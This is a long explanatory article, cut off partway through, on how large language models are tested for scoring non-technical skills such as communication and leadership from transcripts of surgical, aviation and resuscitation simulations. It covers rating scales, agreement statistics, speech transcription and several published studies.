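# Using large language models to score teamwork from transcripts

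## Team skills and how trained people rate them

Airline crews, surgical teams and resuscitation teams practise emergencies in simulators, and an instructor who watches the exercise often scores how well they worked together. In 2025 and 2026 researchers began testing large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for part or all of this job. The model receives a transcript of what the team said and the written criteria an instructor would apply (the rubric), and returns scores, usually with reasons. Some people think models can take over the scoring, while others want them to collect evidence for a human assessor, who would still decide the scores. Much of this dispute depends on older questions about what instructors score, what they use the scores for, and how to tell whether two raters agree.

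Non-technical skills are the social and mental skills that support safe work. They include situational awareness (knowing what is going on and what may happen next), decision making, teamwork and leadership. For example, a surgeon uses technical skill to stitch a blood vessel and non-technical skill to warn the anaesthetist to expect bleeding.

Aviation was the first field to train team skills systematically. Flin and Martin (1998), in *Behavioural Markers for Crew Resource Management*, a report for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, trace the interest to the 1970s, when people became more aware that many accidents came from failures of the crew rather than the machine. The 1977 runway collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife increased this concern. Airlines responded with courses in crew resource management (CRM), which means using all available information, equipment and people to fly safely.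 The early courses resembled business seminars, and some pilots dismissed them as "charm school". Later courses used simulators, where a crew has to work through a complex emergency together.

Medicine followed for similar reasons. Investigators have attributed up to 80% of adverse events to breakdowns such as poor communication or a failure to cross-check drugs, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Anaesthetists’ Non-Technical Skills (ANTS) System Handbook v1.0*. In emergency care, doctors and nurses who may hardly know each other have to restart a heart together, and simulation lets them practise this without risk to a patient.

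Fewer accidents would be the best proof that CRM training works, but crashes are so rare, as Flin and Martin point out, that a change due to the training is hard to detect. Many other things also affect safety. Evaluators therefore turned to observing what crews said and did.

### How a behavioural marker system works

A behavioural marker system is a rating scale that lists observable behaviours for each non-technical skill, with descriptions of good and poor performance. One of the best documented is NOTSS (Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons), which surgeons, psychologists and anaesthetists in Scotland developed from interviews with consultant surgeons, adverse event reports and observation in the operating theatre. *The Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons (NOTSS) System Handbook v1.2* (University of Aberdeen, 2012) divides the skills into four categories of three elements each and gives sample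 behaviours for every element. The table shows one good and one poor behaviour from each category.

| Category | Elements | Good sign | Poor sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Gathering information; understanding information; projecting and anticipating future state | Mentions early what equipment the operation may need later | Tells the anaesthetist about predictable bleeding only once it has started |
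| Decision making | Considering options; selecting and communicating option; implementing and reviewing decisions | Switches to plan B when plan A is failing | Cuts off discussion of other treatments |
| Communication and teamwork | Exchanging information; establishing a shared understanding; co-ordinating team activities | Makes sure the assistant knows what to do | Begins before the equipment is ready |
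| Leadership | Setting and maintaining standards; supporting others; coping with pressure | Gives colleagues credit for good work | Is sarcastic to the nurses |

The rater scores each element, and each category, from 1 to 4. A 4 (good) means a consistently high standard that could serve as an example to others, and a 3 (acceptable) means satisfactory with room to improve. A 2 (marginal) means there is cause for concern, and a 1 (poor) means that the surgeon endangered the patient or might have done so. The rater marks a skill "not applicable" if the operation did not call for it, but gives a 1 if the skill was needed and the surgeon did not show it. The rater has to know enough surgery to judge which of these applies.

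NOTSS includes only behaviours that an observer can see directly or infer from communication. Raters can't observe situation awareness itself, so they infer it from behaviour such as asking the anaesthetist a question, commenting on the scan, or requesting an instrument that may be needed in half an hour. A transcript records most of these behaviours but misses others that NOTSS includes, such as adjusting the lights or monitoring blood loss.

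The University of Aberdeen advises raters using the related ANTS system to watch first and take notes on specific behaviours and omissions, then score the elements, and then the broader categories. It also asks for training and calibration, in which raters practise until they apply a common standard.

NOTSS rates one person, the surgeon. ANTS rates the individual anaesthetist on 15 elements in four categories, using a similar four-point scale. NOTECHS rates each pilot separately in four categories on a five-point scale and ends with a pass or a fail. O'Connor, Hörmann and colleagues (2002) describe and test it in *Developing a method for evaluating CRM skills*. The Team Emergency Assessment Measure (TEAM) rates a whole emergency team. In *Translation and validation of the TEAM-NL instrument for assessing interprofessional team performance*, Marynen, Mommers and colleagues (2026) used its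 11 items on leadership, teamwork and task management, each scored 0 to 4, and an overall rating from 1 to 10.

Individual and team ratings are not always separate. *Teamwork Assessment Tools in Modern Surgical Practice* (Whittaker, Abboudi and colleagues, 2015) reviews a version of NOTECHS adapted for operating theatres, in which the observer scores individuals and then adds up their scores for the team. When raters work from a transcript, individual scores are reliable only if the transcript correctly records who said what.

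### Practice and examination

Formative assessment helps people learn, while high-stakes assessment decides whether they pass, get a licence or are promoted. Educators often call a formal judgement at the end of training "summative". The same scale can serve both purposes, but an error does far more harm in high-stakes assessment. A trainee who gets an unfair 2 during practice can object, and the instructor can explain or withdraw it. An unfair 2 in an examination may end a career, and an undeserved 3 may put an unsafe surgeon in charge of patients.

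NOTSS belongs mainly to the first kind. Its designers meant it for debriefing, the guided discussion in which a team or trainee reviews a performance afterwards. The consultant uses the element scores to raise specific points and the category scores to discuss performance more generally. In early trials this took under five minutes. In aviation, Flin and Martin regard the trainer's skill in debriefing as critical to an effective simulator session, because the debriefing is where a crew can evaluate and improve its performance.

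The Royal College of Surgeons of Edinburgh's *The Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons (NOTSS) System Handbook v2.0* (2019) advises against using the scale for formal summative assessment, as the 2012 edition did. But the college notes that many training programmes now include NOTSS evaluations of their trainees.

Aviation has gone further towards formal judgement, though cautiously. A pilot fails under NOTECHS if their behaviour endangers or could endanger flight safety, and is then recommended for more training. European rules of 1999 said the purpose of assessing CRM skills was to give the individual feedback, identify who needs retraining, and improve the training. In Flin and Martin's surveys, five of 11 UK airlines had a list of behavioural markers, and none of the five used it for formal assessment. Six of the 14 airlines elsewhere that had such systems used them for formal assessment.

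### Agreement, and agreement by luck

Studies of model scoring compare a model's ratings with an instructor's, two instructors' ratings with each other, or a model's ratings with its own from an earlier run. They use different statistics, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same ratings.

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same score. It is easy to grasp and tends to flatter, because raters will sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *a* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

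kappa = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Researchers often describe kappa values with a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

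Suppose two raters, A and B, judge 20 teams as good or poor.

| | B says good | B says poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A says good** | 17 | 2 | 19 |
| **A says poor** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | 18 | 2 | 20 |

Raters A and B agree on 17 of 20 teams, or 85%. A says "good" 95% of the time and B 90% of the time. If each gave verdicts at those rates without looking at the teams, both would say "good" in 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 of cases and both would say "poor" in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. Chance agreement is therefore 0.86, slightly more than their actual agreement. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or about −0.07.

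So two raters who agree on 85% of teams score worse than chance on kappa. This "kappa paradox" arises when nearly all verdicts fall on one side. If the same raters had judged a more mixed group, both rating nine teams "good" and eight "poor" and disagreeing on three, agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would be 0.70. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) reports a real example, in which three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. On one feature that nearly all the trials shared, observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04.

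The statistician Kilem Gwet thought that kappa estimates chance agreement badly in such cases. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) assumes that raters guess only when they are unsure, and that an agreement is due to chance only if it involves a guess. A guess between two categories matches half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximates it from how evenly the ratings are split, assuming less guessing when the split is more lopsided. The resulting coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa, but its chance term is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "good" verdicts. Here π is 0.925, so the chance term is about 0.14 and AC1 is (0.85 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14), or about 0.83.

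The whole gap between −0.07 and 0.83 comes from that one term, which is 0.86 in kappa and 0.14 in AC1. Zec and colleagues prefer AC1 in general because of the paradox. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, disagree. They show that 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two independent raters with the same rate of "good" verdicts would *disagree*, so it is odd to subtract it from observed agreement. It also means that AC1 can be high when the two sets of ratings are unrelated. In the example, raters who ignored the teams and kept to their usual rates would be expected to agree on 86% of the teams, for an AC1 of 0.84, slightly higher than the real pair's 0.83.

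That is a serious objection for anyone scoring teams, because training groups often contain few poor ones. A high AC1 from such a group shows that both raters usually say "good", but not that either would recognise a poor team, and A and B never agreed that a team was poor. The negative kappa is also weak evidence against them, because it would have risen from −0.07 to 0.44 if A had also called one of B's two poor teams poor. With numbers this small, the table of raw verdicts is more informative than either coefficient. Vach and Gerke also warn against applying the Landis and Koch labels to AC1, which is usually higher than kappa, often by a lot.

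### Near misses on a longer scale

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, even though on a scale of 1 to 4, a 3 against a 4 is a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 4. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Linear weights give a one-point gap two thirds of the credit for an exact match and a two-point gap one third. Quadratic weights give eight ninths and five ninths. A three-point gap gets no credit under either.

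Gwet's AC2 applies such weights to AC1, so it suits ordered scores like those of NOTSS. It is less distorted than kappa when most scores are alike, but Vach and Gerke note that it can also be high when the raters' scores are not associated.

The choice of weights can matter as much as the choice of coefficient. For one set of ratings in *Detection of grey zones in inter-rater agreement studies*, weighted kappa is 0.67 with linear weights and 0.80 with quadratic weights, while AC2 rises from 0.76 to 0.88 with the same change. Readers therefore need to know both the coefficient and the weights to interpret a value such as 0.88.

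### The rater who is always a point higher

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose rater A gives four teams 1, 2, 2 and 3, and rater B gives the same teams 2, 3, 3 and 4. The Pearson correlation, the usual kind, is a perfect 1, even though the raters disagree on every team and B finds a performance "acceptable" where A sees cause for concern. This happens because the correlation compares each score with that rater's own average. A averages 2 and B averages 3, so both place the first team one point below average and the last team one point above, and the constant difference between the raters has no effect. For this reason, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, advise against using correlation in place of a proper measure of agreement.

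Raters who score higher than the reference raters are lenient, and correlation is blind to leniency as long as it is even.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) can take the difference between raters' averages into account. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between those rated, rather than from differences between raters or random error. In the four-team example, the variance between teams is 0.67, the variance between the two raters' averages is 0.50, and there is no random error. An ICC for *absolute agreement* counts the difference between raters as error, and is 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.50), or 0.57. An ICC for *consistency* leaves that difference out, and is 1. Consistency is enough for ranking teams, but absolute agreement matters when there is a fixed pass mark, as *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out for a quite different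 kind of rating.

An ICC can also describe either a single rater's score or the average of several raters' scores. Averages are more reliable because individual quirks partly cancel out. Marynen and colleagues, who had instructors score 104 simulated resuscitations with TEAM, report an ICC of 0.68 for the average of two instructors and 0.78 for the average of three. They classify 0.50 to 0.75 as "moderate" and 0.75 to 0.90 as "good". They give no figure for one instructor alone, but the standard formula for converting between the two kinds of ICC gives a little over 0.5. A single model's ICC is therefore not comparable with the ICC of a panel's average.

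*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) lists ten forms of the ICC and recommends that researchers state which one they used. The ICC also depends on how much the rated teams differ. If all the teams are about equally good, the ICC will be low even when the raters are never more than a point apart.

Error measures avoid that last problem because they measure how far apart two scores are in points on the scale. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap. Root mean square error squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so large misses weigh more. A model that is off by one point on each of four teams has a value of 1 on both measures. If it is exactly right on two teams, one point off on the third and three points off on the fourth, the mean absolute error is still 1 but the root mean square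 error rises to 1.58. Both measures ignore the direction of the gap, so telling whether the model was lenient or harsh requires the average gap with its plus or minus sign. Both also have to be read against the length of the scale, because one point is a small error on TEAM's total of 44 but separates "acceptable" from "marginal" on NOTSS.

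## How a language model turns a recording into scores

Before large language models, programs that analysed team talk had to learn from examples that people had scored or labelled. *Automated Team Discourse Modeling* (Foltz, Martin and colleagues, 2006) used latent semantic analysis to predict how well teams flew a simulated drone. This statistical method estimates how close two texts are in meaning from the words that tend to occur together. Researchers later trained classifiers built on BERT, an early language model, to sort each utterance (one stretch of speech by one person) into a category such as "question" or "acknowledgement".

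A large language model can work from written instructions with few or no examples, so an instructor can switch rubrics by editing a page of text. A BERT classifier would need a new set of labelled utterances. Neither model can assess anything missing from the transcript.

### From microphones to a transcript

In the invented six-line example below, a surgeon is removing a gallbladder by keyhole surgery when the patient starts to bleed. The "open set" in line 2 means the instruments for switching to open surgery.

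| Line | Time | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | Surgeon | There's more bleeding here than I'd like. Suction, please. |
| 2 | 14:02:18 | Nurse | Suction's on. Do you want the open set ready? |
| 3 | 14:02:24 | Surgeon | Not yet. |
| 4 | 14:02:41 | Anaesthetist | Pressure's dropped to seventy over forty. How much has he lost? |
| 5 | 14:02:49 | Surgeon | About half a litre, and I can't see where it's coming from. If I haven't got control in two minutes, we open. |
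| 6 | 14:02:58 | Anaesthetist | Two minutes. I'm calling for blood now. |

Software has to work out from the recording what was said, when, and by whom, and it can get any of these wrong.

The simplest way to know who is speaking is to give everyone a microphone. Garces, Fernandez-Nieto and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable LLM-based Coding of Dialogue in Healthcare Simulation*, put headset microphones on nursing students and recorded each student on a separate channel. The participants in *Generative AI in simulation debriefings* wore lapel microphones, but the software still made small mistakes about who was speaking, especially when facilitators spoke over a loudspeaker.

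Speech recognition software, such as OpenAI's Whisper, then turns the sound into text. The usual measure of its accuracy is

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken.

Suppose the software transcribes the first sentence of line 5 as "About half litre, and I can see where it's coming from" and gets the second sentence right. It has left out "a" and written "can" instead of "can't", so two of the line's 22 words are wrong, a word error rate of 9%. Leaving out "a" doesn't change the meaning, but writing "can" makes it appear that the surgeon has found the source of the bleeding.

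Garces and colleagues checked Whisper's transcripts against 811 utterances they had transcribed by hand. They found a word error rate of 8.9%, which they considered good enough for their purposes. That is a good result for a busy simulated ward, but word error rate counts a mistake in a drug dose the same as a mistake in a minor word like "the".

Speech recognisers also often leave out filler words such as "uh" and "oh". In *Prompting Whisper for Joint Speech Transcription and Diarization* (2026), Whisper caught only 7% of the most common fillers before the researchers tuned it, and 63% afterwards. Most readers don't want these sounds in a transcript, but in an emergency an "mm" may be the only sign that a colleague heard an instruction.

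When several people share a microphone, the system also needs diarisation, the automatic division of a recording by speaker. Diarisation software groups stretches of speech that sound like the same voice and labels them "speaker 1", "speaker 2" and so on. Somebody still has to record which speaker is the surgeon, for example. *VoxCare* (2026), a study of hospital staff who wore microphones at work, distinguishes three kinds of error: missing speech, mistaking noise or silence for speech, and confusing one speaker with another.

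Diarisation and transcription can need different versions of the same recording. Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence*, worked mainly with police body-camera recordings, which are full of wind, sirens and people talking at once. They found that removing background noise improved diarisation but made transcription worse, probably because it also alters details of speech that the recogniser relies on. Their system therefore sends a cleaned copy of the recording to the diarisation software and a copy with only the loudness adjusted to the speech recogniser. It then matches the two results by time and assigns each word to the speaker whose segment overlaps it most. If a word overlaps no segment, it goes to the speaker of the nearest segment within a set limit.

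This matching depends on accurate timing, and timing is least accurate when people talk over each other. *Prompting Whisper for Joint Speech Transcription and Diarization* reports that words in a short overlap come out one after another, as if the speakers had taken turns. In a long overlap, the software can give every word in the segment the same time. Teams tend to talk over each other in a crisis, when an assessor most needs to know who spoke first.

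### The prompt, the answer and the checks

The finished transcript goes to the model inside a prompt, together with the criteria and the instructions. A short NOTSS prompt for the bleed might read:

> Below is a transcript of an operation, with line numbers, times and roles. Rate only the surgeon, on the elements "exchanging information" and "selecting and communicating option". Use 4 for good, 3 for acceptable, 2 for marginal and 1 for poor. Give 1 if the situation called for the skill and the surgeon did not show it. Give N/A if the situation did not call for it. For every score, quote the exact words that support it, with their line numbers, and give a reason in one sentence.

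The prompt asks about elements and not whole categories. The Royal College of Surgeons of Edinburgh recommends this for people who are new to NOTSS, because element ratings relate more directly to what the rater observed. A model might answer:

| Element | Score | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | 2 | Line 4: "How much has he lost?" Line 5: "About half a litre" | The surgeon reported the blood loss only when the anaesthetist asked. |
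| Selecting and communicating option | 4 | Line 5: "If I haven't got control in two minutes, we open." | The surgeon told the team what would happen next and when. |

Another rater could defend a 3 for exchanging information. The surgeon did mention the bleeding in line 1, and the transcript doesn't show whether the anaesthetist heard it or was watching the screen. An instructor can see from the quotations which words the score is based on, and can disagree with the interpretation.

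In a working system, the answer usually comes in a format that other software can read, such as JSON, which gives each piece of information a named field. Before a person checks the answer, an ordinary program can confirm that both elements have a score, that the scores are on the scale, and that each quotation appears word for word in the line given. The program can't check whether "About half a litre" is good evidence for a score of 2.

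Stricter checks can exclude useful evidence. For example, a rule that all evidence about the surgeon must be in the surgeon's own words would throw out the anaesthetist's question in line 4, which is the best evidence that the surgeon had not volunteered the information.

Omissions are even harder to support with quotations. If the anaesthetist had not asked and the surgeon had never mentioned the blood loss, the failure would have been worse, but the transcript would have contained less evidence of it. A rater who knows surgery can notice that something is missing. A model may notice too, but it would have no line to quote, so a program that checks quotations could not verify its finding.

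The user also sets the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. At a temperature of 0, the model always chooses the most probable next word. At higher temperatures, it sometimes chooses a less probable one, so a second run on the same transcript can produce a different answer and perhaps a different score.

With the example prompt, the model produces scores. In other systems, it labels every utterance or collects evidence of each skill without scoring it. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another.

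### Labelling each utterance

Garces and colleagues tested labelling on a large scale. Their nursing students worked in teams of four in a simulated ward with four manikins as patients. Two students started the exercise and called in the other two when a patient deteriorated. The debriefing starts as soon as the exercise ends, so the labels had to be ready within minutes, and privacy rules often prohibit sending such recordings to outside servers. The researchers therefore used a model they could run on their own machine, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is small by current standards.

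The researchers used six labels: task allocation, handover, sharing information, escalation (saying that the situation calls for more help), questioning and acknowledging. Two researchers first labelled 756 utterances independently and reached a kappa above 0.7 on every label. One researcher then labelled the rest.

The 35 teams produced 11,647 utterances. Garces and colleagues removed almost two thirds of these before the test because they fitted none of the six labels, which left 4,057. This made the task easier than real use, where a model would also have to recognise that most utterances need no label. The study doesn't measure how often a model would label those utterances anyway.

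The main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the utterances deserving a label that the model finds. If *P* is precision and *R* is recall, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose a transcript contains 16 questions, and a model labels ten utterances as questions, eight of them correctly. Its precision is 0.80, its recall is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.62. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 values for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

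Garces and colleagues compared four prompts:

- The basic prompt described the model's role, defined each label and gave three examples of each.
- The rules prompt added decision rules. For instance, an utterance containing a commitment such as "Let me..." counts as task allocation.
- The context prompt kept the rules and told the model to consider the three preceding utterances. It also told the model to leave a label off unless it was at least 95% sure, although the wording in the paper is "uncertainty", presumably by mistake.
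- The metadata prompt kept the rules and added who was speaking to whom.

They ran each prompt with eight batch sizes, from 1 to 70 utterances for the model to label at once. The table gives the macro F1 for four of the eight, and the time needed for one simulation session at the two smaller sizes.

| Prompt | Batch of 1 | Batch of 20 | Batch of 50 | Batch of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.61 (13 min) | 0.51 (2 min) | 0.52 | 0.39 |
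| Rules | 0.60 (35 min) | 0.60 (2 min) | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Context | 0.61 (48 min) | 0.61 (2 min) | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Metadata | 0.63 (20 min) | 0.59 (2 min) | 0.37 | 0.19 |

The metadata prompt gave the best result, 0.63, when the model scored one utterance at a time, but this is too slow for a debriefing. Garces and colleagues recommend the context prompt with batches of 20, which was almost as accurate and took just over two minutes. They also write that prompts with rules stay more accurate as batches grow, but their figures support this only for batches of up to 30. With batches of 50 or more, the rules and metadata prompts both did worse than the basic one.

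The result dropped from 0.63 to 0.19 when only the number of utterances per batch changed, while the model, labels and metadata prompt stayed the same. Published results may therefore not be comparable if they used different batch sizes.

F1 also varied widely between labels, which the averages don't show. In the best configuration, it was 0.84 for questioning and 0.82 for acknowledging, but 0.67 for escalation, 0.66 for task allocation, 0.59 for sharing information and 0.19 for handover. F1 for handover never exceeded 0.27 with any prompt or batch size. Questions are easy to recognise from their wording, and they usually end with a question mark in the transcript. A handover consists largely of sharing information, so the two labels overlap, and earlier BERT classifiers also had trouble with handover. Teachers had also reported that the handover label was of limited use in debriefings, so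 the coding scheme may be part of the problem.

Labels are most useful for counting. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used them in *AutoCLC* to measure closed-loop communication in cardiac-arrest training. In closed-loop communication, one person calls out a message and the receiver confirms it, as the anaesthetist does with "Two minutes" in line 6. Their system counts the call-outs and confirmations and sorts the exchanges into effective, incomplete and missed. Its precision was 78.9% for call-outs and 74.3% for confirmations, so about one in five of the call-outs it reported and one in four of the confirmations were wrong.

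Counts can also be correlated with results. In the drone study, Foltz and colleagues found that teams that stated more facts and acknowledged each other more tended to get higher mission scores (correlations of 0.32 and 0.34), while teams that expressed more uncertainty tended to get lower ones (−0.46). These are patterns across many missions, so they don't mean that every expression of uncertainty is a sign of poor teamwork. A surgeon who says "I can't see where it's coming from" is expressing uncertainty that a good team needs to hear.

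A label identifies the kind of remark someone made, not its quality. The nurse's "Do you want the open set ready?" gets the same label as "What time is it?" because both are questions, although the nurse is anticipating what the surgeon may need.

*Feasibility of large language models for assessing and coaching surgeons' non-technical skills* (Obuseh, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could judge quality directly. Human raters watched recordings of 20 robot-assisted operations by nine surgeons, picked out 709 exchanges and rated them with NOTSS. They gave 590 the top score of 4 and the other 119 a lower score. Two small models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, then sorted exchanges into these two groups from the transcripts. They classified 74% and 75% of the 701 test exchanges correctly, while a program that answered "4" every time would have classified 84% correctly.

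The models look better on macro F1. Llama reached 0.62 and Mistral 0.61, while always answering "4" would give 0.46. Llama found 54% of the weaker exchanges, but only a third of those it flagged as weak were. Its feedback would often have criticized a trainee for something the human raters had given full marks. People had also already picked out the exchanges worth judging, which is help the models wouldn't get in routine use.

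### Collecting evidence for each skill

A model can also do this search itself, reading the whole transcript for moments when someone showed a particular skill. Barker, Demirel and colleagues (2026) used a model this way in *Integrating Virtual Reality and Large Language Models for Team-Based Non-Technical Skills Training*, with VORTeX, a virtual operating room where people in different cities can practise together. In the simulation, the team is removing a gallbladder when the patient either bleeds or develops a pneumothorax (air in the space around the lung). The system records speech, gaze and the use of virtual objects, and merges them into one transcript with times and participant identifiers.

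Barker and colleagues ran the model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, on their own equipment to protect privacy. Their prompt contains the transcript, followed by a short description of the four NOTSS categories and their elements, and then three tasks. The model first looks for demonstrations of the skills by anyone in the team, including those who are not surgeons. It then checks its response and corrects it if necessary. Finally, it turns the results into a network, in which an arrow runs from the person who showed a skill to the other person involved. Each arrow is labelled with the skill category, a time and a brief explanation.

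In the invented bleed, line 5 might produce an arrow from the surgeon to the anaesthetist labelled "decision making", and line 2 might produce one from the nurse to the surgeon for situation awareness. An instructor could use these arrows to find the right moments to discuss in a debriefing, but they aren't ratings. The instruction in the prompt is to identify demonstrations of skill, and the network contains no scores from 1 to 4. Unlike NOTSS, the prompt covers the nurse and the anaesthetist as well as the surgeon, and it leaves out the element "exchanging information".

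VORTeX has three safeguards besides the model's check of its own work. The output must follow a fixed format, the time on each arrow must match a real part of the transcript, and the roles must match those recorded for the session. These checks would catch an event at a time when nobody was speaking, or a second surgeon in a session that had only one, but not a real remark that the model had filed under the wrong skill. The self-check might catch that error, but the same model does it in the same run, and Barker and colleagues don't report how often it corrected anything.

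Twelve surgical professionals, nine of them residents (surgeons in training), tried the system for ten minutes each at a conference in 2024. All twelve played the surgeon, and two experienced users played the nurse and the anaesthetist. The table shows the average number of arrows per session for each role, with the standard deviation in brackets. The clustering coefficient measures how much the people someone deals with also deal with each other.

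| Measure | Nurse | Anaesthetist | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows sent | 3.62 (1.56) | 3.46 (1.13) | 2.23 (1.30) |
| Arrows received | 2.77 (1.30) | 2.61 (1.45) | 3.84 (1.77) |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.88 (0.24) | 0.85 (0.23) | 0.92 (0.19) |

Barker and colleagues conclude that the networks match what they expected of an operating room, with the surgeon as the central receiver of information and the nurse as the main initiator. The numbers are weak support for this. The same two people played the nurse and the anaesthetist and knew the scenarios, so they may have sent more arrows because they knew what was coming. Barker and colleagues caution against reading the networks as measurements of real teams. In a group of three, the clustering coefficient depends largely on whether the other two people deal with each other, so high values are unsurprising. The averages also fit thirteen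 sessions but not twelve, because no whole number of arrows divided by twelve gives 3.46 or 3.62.

Under the prompt's rules, an arrow starts from the person who showed the skill, so the same figures also mean that the model credited the surgeons, on average, with fewer demonstrations of skill than either of their helpers. The surgeons were busy trainees in an unfamiliar headset and may really have shown these skills less often, or the model may favour people who announce things. Only a comparison with human raters could show which explanation is right.

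In the methods section, Barker and colleagues describe comparing the model's output with expert NOTSS annotations for some of the sessions, using percent agreement and kappa. The results section contains no figures from this comparison, and in the discussion they write that it has not yet taken place. They also call the model's configuration deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. But the temperature was 0.6, which makes the output partly random, and they did not measure how much the model's networks change from run to run. Participants gave an average rating of 4.42 out of 5 to the statement that continued use would improve their non-technical skills. This is encouraging for the simulator, but it isn't evidence that the model's analysis was correct.

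### Giving one score per skill

To give an overall score, the model has to find the relevant moments, judge them and weigh them against each other. During the bleed, the surgeon was slow to report the blood loss but clear about the plan. Both belong partly to communication, and NOTSS has no formula for combining them into a category score. A model that finds all the right evidence can still weigh it differently from an instructor.

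One way to simplify scoring is to prompt the model separately for each item. *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (2025) did this with a 28-item scale for medical interviews, and the model returned a score and a justification for each item. The scale runs from 1 to 5 but describes only three levels, so the researchers wrote descriptions for 2 and 4 and had medical educators check them. A human rater with some training can often guess what lies between "poor" and "adequate", but written descriptions at least give the model and the instructor the same standard.

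Foltz and colleagues instead predicted a score from the whole transcript at once. Their program found the ten most similar transcripts from other teams and averaged those teams' mission scores, giving more weight to closer matches. Across 67 transcripts from 11 teams, the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.76, or 0.63 after a correction for each team having flown several missions. The predictions come without reasons, so an instructor could learn that a team resembled weak teams but not what it should have done differently.

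A whole-transcript score can also reflect things unrelated to skill. Foltz and colleagues used a related method, which also counted how often each person spoke, on transcripts from F-16 simulators. Its predictions correlated at 0.42 with expert ratings of overall communication and at 0.80 with the team's identification number. The transcripts evidently contained more information about which team was talking than about how well it communicated. Large language models work differently, but the same risk applies because a team's vocabulary or accent (through transcription errors) could affect its score. A justification offers some protection if the stated reasons are the ones that determined the score.

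Other skills don't show up in the words. In the interview study, a transcript was enough to score 26 of the 28 items, but the pacing of the interview and non-verbal encouragement needed other kinds of data. *ASTRA* (2026), a training system for air-traffic controllers, scores radio calls with a language model and a set of fixed rules that penalise wrong terms and dangerous errors. It does not score planning or conflict resolution, because those require someone to observe how the controller behaves over time. NOTSS has the same problem with the 17 seconds between lines 3 and 4, where the transcript is blank and the surgeon may have been working calmly towards the source of the bleeding or may have frozen.

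## The view that models can take over the scoring

The case for letting models do the scoring begins with a shortage of good assessors, who have to know the work, learn the rating scale and watch the whole performance. Each medical school has to assess hundreds of practice interviews a year, according to *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews*, and students typically wait days or weeks for feedback. Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment in Team Problem-Solving Exercises in Computing Education*, describe similar delays in exercises where small teams respond to a simulated cyber attack. By the time feedback arrives, participants may have forgotten what they did. Instructors who hurry tend to give general comments that don't address each team's needs. Švábenský and colleagues therefore want software to assess every team within minutes, with no human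 involved.

Automatic feedback could also let people practise more often. *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 51 health professionals and students. About half practised with SOPHIE, a simulated cancer patient on a screen, and received automatic feedback. The others read about the same skills. Before and after, everyone talked to an actor playing a patient, and human raters scored these conversations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the SOPHIE group improved by 0.15 and the reading group by 0.06. The trial can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the practice, but the two together were clearly more effective than reading.

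Supporters also expect models to be fairer because they can apply one rubric to everyone. Human raters get tired, and some are stricter than others, so a trainee's score depends partly on who is watching.

All this is worth little if the scores are wrong. Teamwork can't be measured physically, so researchers check the models' scores against experts' scores. Supporters argue that if a model agrees with experts as closely as they agree with each other, a school loses nothing by using it in place of another expert.

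### SOPHIE 2.0

*Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best results of this kind. Its system, SOPHIE 2.0, lets clinicians practise alone in a web browser with simulated patients in 24 scenarios. It scores three skills: "Empower" (which includes finding out whether the patient is ready for serious news), "Be Explicit" (giving the news clearly) and "Empathize" (offering emotional support).

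To choose a scoring model, the researchers used the 102 recorded conversations with actors from the earlier trial. Five people had rated each conversation: the actor who played the patient and four other professional patient actors who watched the video. The researchers gave the transcripts and the same rubric to ten model configurations. They tested four newer models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini) with both a low and a high amount of reasoning before the answer, along with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. They chose GPT-5.4 with low reasoning. Its overall scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.759, and its mean absolute error of 0.106 was the smallest of the ten.

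They then compared the model with the average of all the human ratings, and each human source with the average of the other human sources. The 13 actors who played patients counted as one source.

| Rating source | Correlation | ICC | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning | 0.759 | 0.746 | 0.106 |
| Actors who played the patient | 0.680 | 0.633 | 0.155 |
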